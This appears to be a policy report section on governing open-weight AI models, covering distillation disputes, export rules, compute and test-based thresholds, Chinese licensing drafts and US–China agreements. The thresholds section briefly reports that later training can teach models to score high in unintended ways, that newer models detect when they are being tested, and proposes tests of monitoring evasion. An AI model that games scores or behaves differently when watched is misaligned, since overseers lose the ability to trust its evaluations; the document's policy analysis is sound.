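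So far companies have done more than governments about distillation. Anthropic said in February that it had found more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude linked to Moonshot, involving hundreds of fraudulent accounts, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. In November Reuters reported that American officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy, and one of Reuters' sources said this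 was partly why GLM-5.5 was delayed.

These defences depend on the leading models staying closed. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, a rival could copy the model directly, without fraudulent accounts.

Publication is the last point at which a government can stop a model from spreading, but American export law has mostly left it unregulated. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but, according to the law firm King & Spalding, excluded all open-weight models, as well as closed ones trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open development outside the controls. No administration enforced the January rule, and the November rule formally abolished it.

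Congress could require a test or a licence before an American company publishes a dangerous model. The company might then argue that weights are a form of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

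Export controls would be a clumsy substitute for testing models before publication. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. A test avoids both problems because it applies to the model and not to each user.

### After publication

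Once the weights are public, a court could still order Hugging Face, which must obey American law, to delete them. That would stop only casual users, because Kimi K3 fits on one large hard drive and Chinese websites can also host the file.

Cloud companies are a better target than websites because large models need chips that few people own. Officials could easily check whether an American company was offering a banned model to its customers. They would find it much harder to police a customer who rents bare chips and loads a private file onto them, since the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's data. A list of banned files would not help much, because a small amount of further training changes the weights.

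A government can control which models ordinary businesses use, because they mostly comply with the law, but it has almost no control over private copies. The police can investigate someone who has used a model to commit a crime, but they have no practical way to find every hard drive that holds a copy.

### Why compute thresholds lose force

Several of these controls depend on measuring computing power. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the November rule has its limit of about 750 chips. Fixed numbers like these cover less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. If training a certain model takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years an equally capable one needs

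10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

operations. The last column of the table shows how long 750 H100 chips would take, assuming that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 107 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |

So in two years, a company below the chip limit could need only a few months to train a model that is out of its reach today. The calculation assumes that the gains continue at the same rate and that everyone learns the new methods. It also leaves out the experiments that come before the final training run.

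If a model can help someone make a biological weapon today, an equally good one can do so in two years unless defences have improved, even though the leading developers will have much better models by then. A law that covers the first model because of its training compute will not cover the second.

Even the newest models can fall below these thresholds. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. The largest may still have used more, since Kaplan was describing most of the models, not all. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had already cited an estimate that GPT-5 took less computing in pretraining than its predecessor.

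Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that Anthropic has recommended since June that laws covering large developers use 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

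A threshold of 10²⁵ would be a clear improvement, but at a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more harmless models. A law can partly address this by exempting small developers, as New York's does, or by letting an agency update the threshold.

### Thresholds based on tests

Lawmakers could instead measure what models can do, but they would need a good measure. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI recently proposed that developers agree on a speed limit based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan objected that later training can make a model far more capable without changing that number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* includes his examples. The ability score in those examples comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

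| Model | Prediction error | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on prediction error would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers would learn to game any single number and might rely more heavily on later training. Such training can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developer did not intend. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

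Tests of finished models can miss dangerous abilities. They also come after the developer has spent the money on training, when it has a strong reason to want the model to pass. METR has warned that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan acknowledges that newer models are more likely to detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

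The two kinds of threshold work best together. Officials can use a low compute threshold to decide which large developers must submit models for testing, and then use the test results to decide whether a developer may publish its model. A compute threshold that only triggers a test can be low without doing much harm, since testing delays a safe model's release by a few weeks at most.

### When the strongest open models come from abroad

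An American testing law would not apply to a Chinese company that publishes a model in China. Washington could forbid Americans to use the model, but Dario Amodei argued in Anthropic's July reply to the open letter that such a ban would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Another article in Just Security argues that if American open models were banned as well, universities, start-ups and foreign governments would turn to Chinese models, since many of them can't afford to depend on expensive closed systems.

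In November Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder measure, which would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb would have to state on its website that it uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model, to help people search proposed regulations.

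The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China went further in their report, which followed a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them. The recommendations also include a national effort to build American open-weight models, tougher action against distillation, and a component list showing which AI models a product contains. Congress has not enacted any of the recommendations.

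These measures could protect the organisations that follow them. A power company has good reason to worry about hidden behaviour in a model that a foreign developer trained, and a list of components would help it find out whether its software contains such a model. However, the investigation did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies. The measures also do not stop criminals from downloading the same models.

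China's government could do much more, because it has authority over the developers before they publish. Some foreign observers took President Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness" as a sign that it wouldn't use that authority. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi's next point in the same speech was about keeping AI secure and controllable. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang expected a system with three levels, in which developers could release basic models freely, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

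In October China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get a licence before exporting the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten in ability or certain other respects. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition. Four met the second, including Kimi K3, but a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The third is harder to avoid, but it is very vague because rankings disagree and the draft does not name one.

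The draft is unclear on whether publishing weights counts as an export. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, and the registration form covers exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to include open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the draft has not stopped such releases so far.

A strict version of China's rules on frontier models would keep the strongest Chinese models away from foreign criminals more effectively than anything Washington has done. But according to ChinaTalk, the rules are meant mainly to protect Chinese intellectual property. A strict version would also leave China's most capable models with Chinese companies and the Chinese government, the outcome Amodei fears most.

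### What governments have agreed

Amodei accepts that the mandatory tests he wants would have to include China. The two governments would need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and what happens when a model fails the tests. They would probably not share their tests, because good questions about weapons reveal what a country knows about making them. But each could test its own companies' models and tell the other only whether they had passed.

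For open models, such an agreement would be unusually easy to check. CAISI has already tested published Chinese models, and Chinese testers could do the same with American ones. If one country kept approving dangerous releases, the other would find out, although it could not undo them. Neither country could check the other's private models this way. Inspectors would have to watch data centres, which gets harder as powerful models need less computing. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) says that for this reason Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for most proposed treaties. One proposal would have let everyone publish better algorithms, because inspectors would be monitoring every data centre large enough to use them dangerously.

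Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, since an engineered virus would threaten China as well. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks. These steps fall far short of a system for testing models.

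On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because China did not sign, the Call does not cover the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models.

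Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact has a better chance than the Paris Call of bringing in the main developers. It is still a proposal, and a group that large may agree only on general principles.

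American politicians may also decide that the country is never far enough ahead to accept limits. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that if the implicit answer is always "larger", getting ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

### What a delay is worth

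None of these controls is complete, but controls on the next model can give countries some of the time they need to build stronger defences. Some people conclude that governments should not bother with controls. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor, who argues that countries should strengthen their own defences instead because "you can't stop software at the border". This is right about files that are already public.

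Enforcement is easier than the number of downloads suggests. Millions of people can copy Kimi K3, but only a few companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, have the money and chips to train open models near the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A testing rule that covered a dozen developers in two countries would cover nearly all the models that matter. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument, that banning open models is a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

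Suppose Moonshot releases an open model every six months, and each one matches the closed models of three months earlier. A new ability in a closed model then takes an average of six months to appear in an open one from Moonshot, because the three-month lag is followed by an average wait of three months for the next release. If chip controls stretch the interval between releases to a year, the average wait rises to six months and the total to nine. If defenders repair half of their remaining flaws every three months, they will have 12.5% left after nine months instead of 25% after six.

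The real gain could be smaller if another developer releases a similar model in the meantime, or larger if having fewer chips for training puts Moonshot's models further behind. Either way, the gain is temporary. As training gets cheaper, organisations beyond the few companies that governments can supervise now will be able to build models with today's dangerous abilities.

The delay also has a drawback for anyone who accepts the first-mover argument. Chip controls that keep a new ability from criminals for three more months also keep it from the hospitals, universities and small companies that rely on open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government would have the ability to themselves for longer, and the November rule places no new duties on the American developers whose lead it extends.
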